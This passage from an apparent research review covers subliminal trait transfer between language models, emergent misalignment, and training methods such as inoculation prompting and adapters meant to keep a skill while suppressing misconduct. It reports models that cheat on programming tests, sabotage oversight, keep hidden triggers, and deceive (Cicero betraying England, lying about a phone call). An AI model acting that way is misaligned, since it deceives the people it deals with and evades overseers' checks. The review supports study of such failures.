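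*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrects part of this account. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every adapter size, but small adapters need a higher rate, meaning larger steps during training. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each size, the smallest adapters passed on the trait most strongly. With 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly, so the disappearance that Nief and colleagues observed applies to smaller datasets. Repeating 10,000 lists forty times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

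Feng and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever simple change fits the data. A large adapter can memorise a few thousand lists one by one. When the adapter is small or there are very many lists, memorising is harder, and the simpler change is for the student to become more like the teacher that wrote them, including its preference for cats. Keeping a model close to its original weights is a common precaution against unwanted side effects of fine-tuning, but in these experiments it made the hidden trait transfer more easily.

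A student model sometimes picks up the topic of its teacher's preference without the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

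#### What remains unexplained in closed models

The original effect was strongest and most consistent in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them, so outside researchers can't check whether it uses adapters or how large they are. The service might use small adapters, or these models might acquire traits from fewer examples for reasons unrelated to adapters. Either explanation could fit the results.

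Repeating the experiments may also be difficult. Van der Weijden and colleagues studied only open models because, they report, the fine-tuning service for the GPT-4 models was no longer available, although *Story Imprinting* used a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned through OpenAI. The effect was nearly absent in Ministral, and this is unexplained, so even full access to a model's weights would not guarantee an answer.

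### From built datasets to ordinary demonstrators

Researchers generated nearly all of this training text to carry a particular trait. Vetter and colleagues tested whether text written by people works as well. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful-character features, and found many descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. For three features, they selected up to 1,000 documents, tidied the formatting and gave each document a matching user request. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers inspired by the same documents. The table shows the results for Gemma 3, with harmful medical advice as a reference.

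| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 pieces of harmful medical advice, written by Claude | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 documents written by people | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 new answers by GPT-4o-mini, inspired by the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human documents mostly made the model incoherent. Training on new answers inspired by random documents produced only 4.0% misaligned answers, so the content matters as well as the form. Vetter and colleagues cannot tell whether the synthetic answers worked because they look like an assistant's replies or because a model phrased them. They know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written text caused emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found something close to it, but only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned before the training.

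These results are reassuring about villains in web text, but they are weaker evidence about skilled people who break norms, because a page about a fictional tyrant is not an example of good work. A model that cheats on real programming tasks is more like the fast driver, because it reaches a useful goal by breaking a rule. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat this way, the models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. But they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active. Their misconduct spread to related kinds of dishonesty, but not to advice about robbing banks.

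The share of bad examples needed also differs greatly between experiments. Wrong health advice had to make up a quarter of the data before misalignment appeared, while sabotage in less than 2% of the stories was enough. One likely reason is that correct and incorrect health answers respond to the same kinds of request, so they train the model toward opposite behaviors. In the stories, the insult marks when sabotage happens, so the harmless stories don't contradict it. Real norm violations often have such a marker too, since people cheat when they expect nobody to check. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can turn a bad influence that has little effect alone into a hidden trait that appears only under a certain condition.

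Dilution nevertheless offers some protection. In the *Story Imprinting* experiments, simple habits persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary conversations, but transfer was much weaker in a base model trained on a mixture resembling pretraining data. Ordinary authors also have different failings that show in different circumstances, so a web corpus rarely repeats one pattern as consistently as a set of 100 sabotage stories.

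The concern is therefore greatest when the skilled demonstrator is a language model. Its answers already have the form of an assistant's replies, its character resembles the assistant's, and it may share a base model with the student, which subliminal learning usually requires. Developers also train on many such answers. Feng and colleagues also studied a related effect, *phantom transfer*, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing lists of numbers. Filters remove every answer that refers to the teacher's favourite country or religion, but students still acquire the preference, even when they start from a different model. Later work found that the remaining text contained faint traces of the preference, which human readers and other models could often identify.

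Filtering out a skilled model's visible violations might therefore not remove its influence. To test this, a developer could take a capable model that cheats when nobody is checking, keep only its honest and correct solutions, and see whether a student trained on them cheats in the same situation. Cloud and colleagues' experiments with code and written reasoning come closest to this test, but the later work on adapters and prompts deals mostly with simple preferences, such as a favourite animal. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which more complex behaviours a student can acquire this way.

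## Training methods that take the skill and leave the unwanted trait

Filtering fails when skill and misconduct appear in the same examples. If the fast driver jumps at least one red light on every trip, deleting the trips with violations leaves nothing to learn from. Several newer methods keep all the examples and change the conditions under which the model trains on them.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls the task *selective generalisation*. The training examples show a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, and the model should carry only the wanted one into new situations. In one of the paper's tests, the examples are reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. The model should learn to answer in French on any subject without becoming broadly misaligned, which often happens to models trained on bad advice.

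Suppressing the unwanted trait is easy if nothing else matters, because a model that learns nothing doesn't learn the trait either. Riché and colleagues also warn against tests in which the wanted trait is a narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the unwanted trait is its spread to other subjects. Any method that stops training from affecting other subjects would pass such a test, but a useful skill has to spread too. They therefore use pairs of traits that both spread, and score each method on two scales:

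$$\text{wanted} = \frac{w - w_{\text{original}}}{w_{\text{clean}} - w_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{unwanted} = \frac{u - u_{\text{original}}}{u_{\text{mixed}} - u_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $w$ and $u$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the wanted and unwanted traits, respectively. "Original" is the model before training, "clean" is a model trained on versions of the examples without the unwanted trait, and "mixed" is a model trained on the unmodified examples. A method that blocks all learning scores 0 on both scales. A perfect method scores 1 for the wanted trait and 0 for the unwanted one.

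### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds a one-sentence instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, fine-tunes the model on the unchanged answers, and removes the instruction after training. For example, a car that takes written instructions could learn from the fast driver's recordings with the instruction "jump red lights when the junction is clear", and then drive without that instruction.

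The reason this can work is that training changes a model only as far as its predictions differ from the examples. Suppose the car would originally jump 5% of clear red lights, while the fast driver jumps 80%. Let $z$ be the score that the car's weights give to jumping, and $b$ the amount that the instruction adds to it. The car then jumps with probability $\sigma(z+b)$, and the slope of the cloning loss is

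$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z+b) - 0.8.$$

Training raises $z$ until the car jumps as often as the driver. If the instruction alone brings the car to 80%, the slope is zero and $z$ doesn't change.

| Amount added by the instruction ($b$) | Jumps with the instruction, before training | Jumps without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 17% |
| 4.33 | 80% | 5% |
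| 6 | 96% | 1% |

The instruction has no obvious effect on how the car corners, so the recordings can still teach cornering in full. But the calculation assumes the instruction adds the same amount before and after training. Real training can also raise $b$, which ties the habit to the instruction instead of preventing it.

Two groups published this method in October 2025 under the same title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested its main prediction, that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the trait in the original model. Across the instructions they tried, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked was 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both flattery and cheating on programming tasks. The rule did not help with one model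 that had not learned to follow instructions, because none of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating when used in training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that the meaning of the instruction matters. A sentence about writing code gave no protection, but a similar sentence that mentioned subtle errors in the code did. The researchers also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish. The same method was less effective with a character who writes in capitals.

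### Results of the two studies

Tan and colleagues used school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B with an instruction to use Spanish. Tested without that instruction, it answered in capitalised English 35% of the time under a standard prompt and 75% when the prompt also asked for brevity. Another version, trained with an instruction to use capitals, answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation 100% and 96% of the time under the same two prompts. No training example showed either combination. In GPT-4.1, unlike in Qwen, the instruction to use Spanish also impaired the learning of capitals, an early sign that inoculation can weaken the wanted trait too.

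They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on cheating at harmless tasks, and on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made the model broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour. These tests have the weakness that Riché and colleagues describe, since nobody wants insecure code. However, the inoculated models did no worse on two tests of general knowledge and science than models trained without the instruction, which is more reassuring.

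Tan and colleagues can also explain why training on insecure code did little harm when the requests said the code was for a security course. The educational request works as an inoculation. When they gave a model trained on these requests the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", some misaligned answers returned, although the original model gave none with the same prompt.

The method can work without a precise description of the problem. In one test, a secret sequence of characters made a model misaligned. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" prevented this, so the developer didn't have to know the sequence. The wording had to be more exact for traits that pass through lists of numbers. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training on numbers from an owl-loving model, and 25% of the time afterwards. Instructions that mentioned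 owls blocked the change, even one about hating them, but an instruction about loving birds did not, so a developer would have needed to know that the trait involved owls.

Wichers and colleagues measured skill more directly. They trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that cheat by returning the one answer needed to pass the visible test. With two of their four inoculation instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. It had probably learned how to follow the request and lay out working code. This is close to learning to drive from the fast driver, though a cheating program shows very little of how to solve the problem.

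In another test, they trained a model on replies from a Reddit debating forum that were both persuasive and abusive. Four of five instructions made its replies less abusive and slightly more persuasive, though the model that judged persuasiveness may score polite replies higher. On a mathematics task, the model learned to solve problems but also to agree with users, and the results depended on small differences in the instruction's wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency to agree considerably, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" reduced it much less.

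#### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning. In a 2025 paper on misalignment that arises from cheating in production reinforcement learning, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used an instruction that presented the cheating as acceptable. According to Riché and colleagues, this reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75–90%, even when the model still learned to cheat. The instruction was valuable because it largely kept cheating from leading to other misconduct, but it did not make the model honest.

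Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite work in which the method only partly protected against cheating itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, so an instruction that permits cheating makes it try cheating more often, and any cheating that succeeds earns reward. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues proposed *recontextualisation* in 2025 to avoid this. The model generates its attempts under a prompt that discourages misconduct, then trains on them under a prompt that encourages misconduct.

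### When the trait returns

An inoculated model may still have learned the trait and show it only in certain contexts. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought misalignment back in Tan and colleagues' insecure-code models. More surprisingly, the prompt "You write secure code" also brought some of it back.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained on data that led some of them to identify as Hitler. Training with one inoculation instruction reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and a prompt to act as a helpful, honest and harmless model raised it significantly. Another instruction asked for the kind of answer a famous twentieth-century person might give. Models trained with that instruction never identified as Hitler when they had no prompt, but did so 90% of the time when prompted with the instruction.

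Riché and colleagues found that misconduct also returned under prompts that forbade it, such as "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice". Similarly, the car would stop at every red light until a passenger asked it not to jump them, and then it would jump them. In the earlier calculation, training has raised $b$, and the model adds this amount for any prompt it represents similarly to the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this explanation. Prompts that brought a behaviour back put the model into an internal state close to the one in training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of one model family.

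Developers can keep the instruction secret, but ordinary requests may resemble it, and malicious users can guess it. The danger differs between models. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request, but made one model less abusive when asked for abuse.

#### Losing the skill along with the trait

Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for how training under an instruction changes any trait once the instruction is gone:

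$$\text{change} = k\,\bigl(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{instructed}}\bigr).$$

$T_{\text{data}}$ is the level of the trait in the examples, $T_{\text{instructed}}$ is the original model's level when given the instruction, and $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over to prompts without the instruction. In 32 comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1.

Suppose the fast driver scores 90 for cornering and the car scores 40. If the instruction concerns only red lights, $T_{\text{instructed}}$ stays at 40 and the car can gain 50 points. An instruction to drive like a daredevil might bring out bolder cornering and raise the score to 70, leaving the car only 20 points to gain. Wichers and colleagues saw this effect with examples that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy,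 because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. When the examples were playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model from learning brevity, and it still learned nearly all the playfulness. The request should therefore describe the violation as narrowly as possible, especially if the skill and the misconduct usually go together.

In a February 2026 forum post, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke objected more broadly that any fixed instruction in training can make *everything* the model learns depend on that instruction, which amounts to a low $k$. Some of inoculation's apparent success would then come from testing the model under a different prompt from the one used in training. This can't be the whole explanation, since instructions unrelated to the trait worked much worse in both of the original studies. But the objection is a good reason to measure the wanted trait in every experiment.

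### Working on the model's internal activity

An instruction can't bring out a trait the model refuses to show, such as hate speech, or an ability it doesn't have yet. Other methods act on the model's internals.

*Preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the unwanted trait to the model's internal activity. In the version that Riché and colleagues used, a language model writes five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The original model answers 50 questions under each prompt, and a judge keeps the pairs of answers that show a clear contrast. The developer then takes the average difference in internal activity between the answers with the trait and those with its opposite. During fine-tuning, the developer adds five times this difference to the activity at one layer for every token, and stops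 when training ends. This pushes the model towards the bad trait, unlike steering a finished model away from toxicity, so that fine-tuning has less need to change the weights in that direction.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, or CAFT, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues also introduced in 2025, removes the trait from the activity during training. The developer compares the model's activity before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and has a person or another model pick out those that represent the unwanted concept. If the columns of $Q$ hold these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, training replaces the activity $h$ with

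$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

During training, CAFT removes the model's activity along the direction for recklessness, so an activity of 3 along that direction and 5 along the direction for French becomes 0 and 5. The trained weights can't use recklessness to predict the examples, so they have to rely on something else. After training, the developer stops removing the concept. Because CAFT doesn't supply the trait, training still pushes the model to fit the reckless examples, and the model may learn to do so without using the chosen directions.

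A *drift penalty* needs no information about the unwanted trait. It keeps the trained policy $\pi$ close to the original policy $\pi_0$ on a separate set of examples, called anchor data:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied this approach in a 2025 forum post, *Selective Generalization*, testing whether a small set of alignment data could keep a model aligned while it learned new capabilities. Riché and colleagues applied the penalty to 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers that showed neither trait. It performed worst overall of all the methods, even when they chose the best of three values of $\lambda$ for each test. That makes sense, because penalizing changes in the answers to ordinary questions discourages French as much as recklessness. Their result doesn't show how well the penalty would work with anchor data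 that demonstrates endorsed conduct in the situations where the unwanted trait would appear.

### Supplying the trait with a removable adapter

Riché and colleagues combine the idea behind inoculation with LoRA adapters, in three steps.

1. They train an *inoculation adapter* on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They attach it to the original model, freeze it, and train a new *task adapter* on the examples that show both traits.
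3. They discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

During the second step, the frozen inoculation adapter already makes the model behave badly, so the task adapter would reduce the loss less by learning the bad behaviour. In most of the tests, attaching the inoculation adapter did lower the loss at the start of training. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, which suggests that some of the learning still depends on whatever is attached during training.

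The examples for the first step don't have to come from the task itself. Adapters trained on general conversations that had been rewritten to be malicious worked about as well as adapters trained on the task's own questions. An engineer could therefore build one adapter for recklessness and reuse it with many skilled drivers.

An inoculation adapter at full strength tends to suppress some of the wanted trait as well. Riché and colleagues therefore tried two versions with *gates*, which are small trained functions that decide for each token how much of an adapter to apply. In the *gated* version, the model can turn down the inoculation adapter where it does not help to predict the examples. In the *complementary* version, turning one adapter down turns the other up. Roughly, if $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ are the two adapters' corrections, the model adds

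$$g(x)\,\Delta_{\text{bad}}(x) + \bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)\,\Delta_{\text{task}}(x), \qquad 0 < g(x) < 1.$$

#### Nine tests and a cipher

The nine tests covered six models, with wanted traits such as French, technical vocabulary and academic references, and unwanted traits such as flattery, hate speech and emergent misalignment. On average, the plain adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait better. The complementary version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary training on the mixed examples, and suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as preventative steering. CAFT and the drift penalty did worse on average.

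No method was best at both, and the ranking changed a good deal from test to test. The confidence intervals for the averages are so wide that Riché and colleagues draw no firm conclusions beyond these nine tests. However, the comparison favoured the older methods, because in four of the tests the researchers used the best of three attempts for both prompting and steering but their first attempt for the adapters.

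The most unusual test used training answers written in French and then enciphered by shifting each letter along the alphabet, the first letter of a word by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on. "Oui" becomes "vcr". The goal was for the model to learn to answer in French without learning to write in cipher. The training data contained no French in plain letters, and before training no instruction could make the model use the cipher. After ordinary training on 50,000 examples, the model began to write French in cipher, though not well. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this. With all three kinds of adapter, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably acquire the cipher.

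The unwanted trait in this test is an ability rather than a value, but the result shows that a model can learn something useful from examples where it always appears alongside the unwanted trait.

Adapters also left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting. In three tests, harmless prompts could bring back misbehaviour after inoculation prompting, but the plain adapter added no such triggers. The gated version left some weak triggers in one test, and the complementary version left clear ones in two, though much weaker than those from prompting. An automated auditor searched for further triggers and found that the plain and gated adapters had added none to the original model's. This would be expected if the trigger was the adapter itself, which is removed before testing.

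A later comparison by Africa and Holmes was less favourable. They trained three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on reckless sports advice that also gave historical background, the wanted trait. The plain inoculation adapter made misalignment harder to bring back with a prompt in two of the three models, but it also erased the historical background. They did not test the gated versions, which Riché and colleagues designed for this problem.

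### Adding a small trusted set

Most of these methods rely on information about what is bad, and not on examples of what is good.

| Method | What it needs about the unwanted trait | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | A sentence asking for it | None |
| Preventative steering | A description, and a model that can act it out | None |
| Concept ablation | Examples or a model that show it, and a judge to choose directions | None |
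| Inoculation adapter | About 5,000 sample answers in most tests, on any subject | None |
| Drift penalty | Nothing | Optional, as anchor data |
| Stratified inoculation | A sentence asking for it | A few clean examples of the skill |

The developer therefore has to know the unwanted trait in advance, except with the drift penalty.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) presents *stratified inoculation*, which combines a description of the unwanted trait with a small trusted set of examples. It is meant for data in which most examples show the skill and the misconduct together, but a few show the skill alone. The bad examples get the usual inoculation instruction. The clean ones get varied prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant facts, requests for good conduct, and an order to reject the inoculation instruction. In a run of 5,000 examples, 250 clean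 ones would each appear about five times and make up a quarter of the training examples.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this with six combinations of model and traits. In all six, the models leaked less of the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't ask for it than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait, nearly as much as models trained entirely on clean examples. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation instruction helped less, so the varied prompts matter as well as the repetition. Even when clean examples made up 1% of the data, repeating them often enough reduced leakage.

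The trusted set has to be strictly filtered. Leakage rose substantially when it contained bad examples, but putting clean examples among the inoculated ones did little harm. An engineer who is unsure whether a trip is lawful should therefore treat it as unlawful. These sorting errors were random, however, and a real classifier's errors may follow a pattern.

The model still misbehaves when someone asks it to. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones, and this misbehaviour fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also tied the misbehaviour to a password, which a developer could delete from users' messages.

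#### A label that nobody can type

Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They first teach the frozen model what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then use the token as the inoculation label, mix in 500 clean examples that make up half of the training, and delete the token before deployment. On sports advice, when the English instruction was typed in, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, but only 0.1% of the time after training with the new token.

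Their programming test most resembles the problem of a skilled rule-breaker. The bad examples cheat by returning the answer the visible test expects, while the clean ones solve the problem. Without inoculation, the models cheated on 87% to 99% of new problems. The table compares an English label with the new token, using the same clean examples for both.

| Model | Label in training | Cheats unasked | Cheats when asked | Correct programs |
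|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | English sentence | 4% | 73% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | New token | 4% | 30% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-31B | English sentence | 6% | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-31B | New token | 5% | 74% | 63% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | English sentence | 6% | 73% | 56% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | New token | 6% | 10% | 56% |

Both labels nearly eliminated unprompted cheating, and the new token also made it harder to get two of the models to cheat by asking. Gemma cheated on request 97% of the time even before training, so it had little resistance to preserve.

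The new token hides the trait without removing it. When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the misconduct returned. Someone with access to the weights could also search for a prompt with a similar effect, which worked on Gemma and partly on OLMo. The method failed on flattery and harassment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a learned token earlier in training and reported that a prompt containing the ordinary word "quarantine" raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51.

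Deleting an unwanted trait can also remove a wanted one. Africa and Holmes compared their new-token method with GRAFT, which sends what the model learns from marked bad examples into separate weights and deletes them afterwards, much as GRAM does with dangerous subjects. GRAFT leaked less of the unwanted trait in 11 of 12 comparisons. But on sports advice, the Gemma model trained with GRAFT gave historical background, the wanted trait, in only 13% of its answers, compared with 89% with the new token. The model learned the wanted trait from the same bad examples, so deleting what they taught removed much of both traits.

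#### Whether the trusted set has to show the skill

The clean examples in these experiments are as skilled as the bad ones, so the skill might have come from the clean ones alone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues checked this by training models on only the small clean set, and these models learned much less of the wanted trait. Training them for longer helped but also made their answers worse. The mixed examples evidently contribute a good deal of the learning.

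They also tested a trusted set without the skill. The bad examples were in French and in capitals, and the clean ones were in neither. The model rarely used capitals afterwards, but it hardly spoke French either. It had apparently learned to associate both traits with the inoculation instruction. This is one test with an artificial pair of traits, but it suggests a problem for an engineer whose lawful drivers are clumsy. If every lawful trip shows poor cornering, the car may learn to treat good cornering like jumping red lights, as something to do only when asked.

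## Tasks in which following the norm is part of the skill

An engineer can teach a car to corner like a fast driver and stop at red lights like a lawful one, because cornering well doesn't require running red lights. In other tasks, conduct and competence are harder to separate. A doctor who comforts a patient with a falsehood has given bad advice, however much medicine the doctor knows. And some games reward lying so heavily that an honest player can hardly win.

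We can compare such tasks by the price of following the norm. Let $V^*$ be the best result that any policy can expect, and $V_{\text{norm}}$ the best result that a policy can expect without breaking the norm. If complete failure scores zero, the price is

$$1 - \frac{V_{\text{norm}}}{V^*}.$$

In driving, the norm only restricts how the driver reaches the destination. Suppose the fast driver makes three trips an hour, and an equally skilful driver who stopped at every red light would make 2.4. Following the norm then reduces the number of trips by 20%, but a learner can still copy nearly everything else the fast driver does.

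In medical advice, honesty is part of doing the job well. If a mole has a 10% chance of being cancerous, a patient who hears that it is nothing may skip the biopsy. Honesty is the best policy when advice is judged by the patient's health, though it seems to make the advice worse when the measure is how satisfied the patient feels that afternoon. A learner can find out from a dishonest expert which moles are dangerous, but not how to tell a frightened patient the truth, because that expert never does it. The trusted doctors therefore have to be good at giving advice as well as honest.

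Success can also depend on breaking the norm. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes Hoodwinked, a text game in which one player has the secret task of killing the others in a house. After each death, the survivors discuss who did it and vote to banish someone. A killer who answers honestly will usually lose, so following the norm reduces performance by close to 100%. Dual-expert learning requires behaviour that is both skilled and safe, and almost none exists for the killer. More advanced language models typically played the killer better than smaller ones and were more likely to talk the others out of banishing them.

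| | Driving | Medical advice | Playing the killer in Hoodwinked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the norm | Rules out some ways of reaching the goal | Belongs to doing the job well | Rules out most ways of winning |
| Price of following it | Moderate | None, if the measure of success is right | Nearly everything |
| What a rule-breaker can teach | Most of the skill | Medical knowledge | How to recognise and predict lies |
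| What the trusted set has to show | Where the limits are | Skilled, honest advice | When to decline, or which games permit lying |

### Learning to negotiate from players who lie

Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, mixes all of these. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and their agreements are not binding. Betrayal can help a player, but a player whom nobody trusts will struggle to find allies.

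Cicero, which researchers at Meta released in 2022, learned to negotiate from people playing Diplomacy online. Its training data, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, contained 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 games, including many lies. The researchers handled the lies in four steps.

1. They estimated how likely each player was to have lied on each turn, partly from how probable it was that someone would then write a message like "you lied to me last turn". They removed the most suspicious 5% of turns and trained a model on the rest to predict players' moves from their conversations.
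2. They used this model to label every message with the moves it implied. A false promise of support got the label "support", even if the sender then attacked.
3. They trained a language model to write the human message when given its label.
4. During play, a planning algorithm supplied the label, which included the move that Cicero intended to make that turn.

In principle, Cicero could learn from a liar how to offer support convincingly, then offer it only when it planned to follow through. The designers kept the skilled liars' messages but changed what the messages were paired with, so that Cicero would not learn to imitate the dishonesty.

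One filter dropped messages that contradicted Cicero's planned moves, though it caught only 65% of the faulty messages in a small test. Honesty of this kind still allowed Cicero to withhold information, and a second filter dropped messages that would make the plan less successful, such as a warning to the player Cicero was about to attack.

It also allowed changes of mind. Cicero updated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and finally chose the action

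$$a^* = \arg\max_a\,\bigl[u(a) + \lambda\log\tau(a)\bigr], \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

Here $u(a)$ is the expected value of the action and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human would choose it after the same conversation. Suppose a human would be a hundred times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. Keeping the promise then gets an advantage of $0.003 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.014$ in the formula. If $u$ runs from 0 to 1, Cicero would break the promise whenever doing so raised the expected value by more than 1.4 percentage points.

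Cicero played 40 games against 82 people who did not know which games included an AI. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

#### Later tests of its honesty

Park and colleagues dispute that description. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany once England believed the promise. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned to betray England before making the promise. On another occasion, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and it later claimed it had been on the phone with a girlfriend.

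Cicero's design may explain both cases. Cicero's own planning produced only the moves for the current turn, while a model that imitated human players supplied the moves for later turns. A promise about what Cicero would do if someone invaded was therefore only loosely connected to its plans. The excuse about the phone call did not concern a move, so the labels could not ensure that it was true.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such things happened. In its 24 games, people knew that some opponents were AI, and Cicero won 20. An automatic detector found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, so the exact rates are unreliable. People nevertheless thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate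 for messages from other people.

Cicero was also less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a person had not planned, it persuaded them 10.9% of the time, while people persuaded each other 21.1% of the time. Honesty could have made it less persuasive, but people may also have trusted it less because they had usually worked out which players were Cicero.

Communication contributed little to Cicero's victories. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, which could have been chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. So Cicero shows that a strong planner can win at Diplomacy while breaking its word less often than people do. It is much weaker evidence that a learner can acquire negotiating skill from liars, because Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero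 had not fully acquired that skill.

### Measuring the price

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses 134 text adventure games to measure how much less agents achieve when they behave well. Its labels mark which possible actions involve deception, theft, killing or other violations. Park and colleagues report that, in the original study, agents trained only for reward achieved the most and behaved worst.

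Pan and colleagues also tried an *artificial conscience*. A language model scores the harmfulness $f$ of each action, and training lowers the estimated value $Q$ of any action whose score passes a threshold $\gamma$:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[f(s,a) > \gamma].$$

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games. It also tested a method that leaves the trained agent unchanged and mixes its choices equally with those of a classifier that avoids one type of violation. In the table, points are a percentage of the maximum, and violations are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

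| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Trained for reward, then mixed with a classifier | 15.6 | 100 |
| Llama 2, asked to reach the goals | 12.8 | 104 |
| Llama 2, also asked to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 |

Training with the conscience reduced the agent's points by 7% and removed 91% of the violations beyond those of the random agent, so most of the extra violations were unnecessary for success. Mixing in the classifier after training reduced the points by almost half, probably because an agent trained with a conscience can look for other ways to score while it learns, whereas the later correction pushes the agent off the only routes it has learned. But even the agent with a conscience broke about as many norms as the random agent, so these figures don't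 measure how much full compliance would reduce the points.

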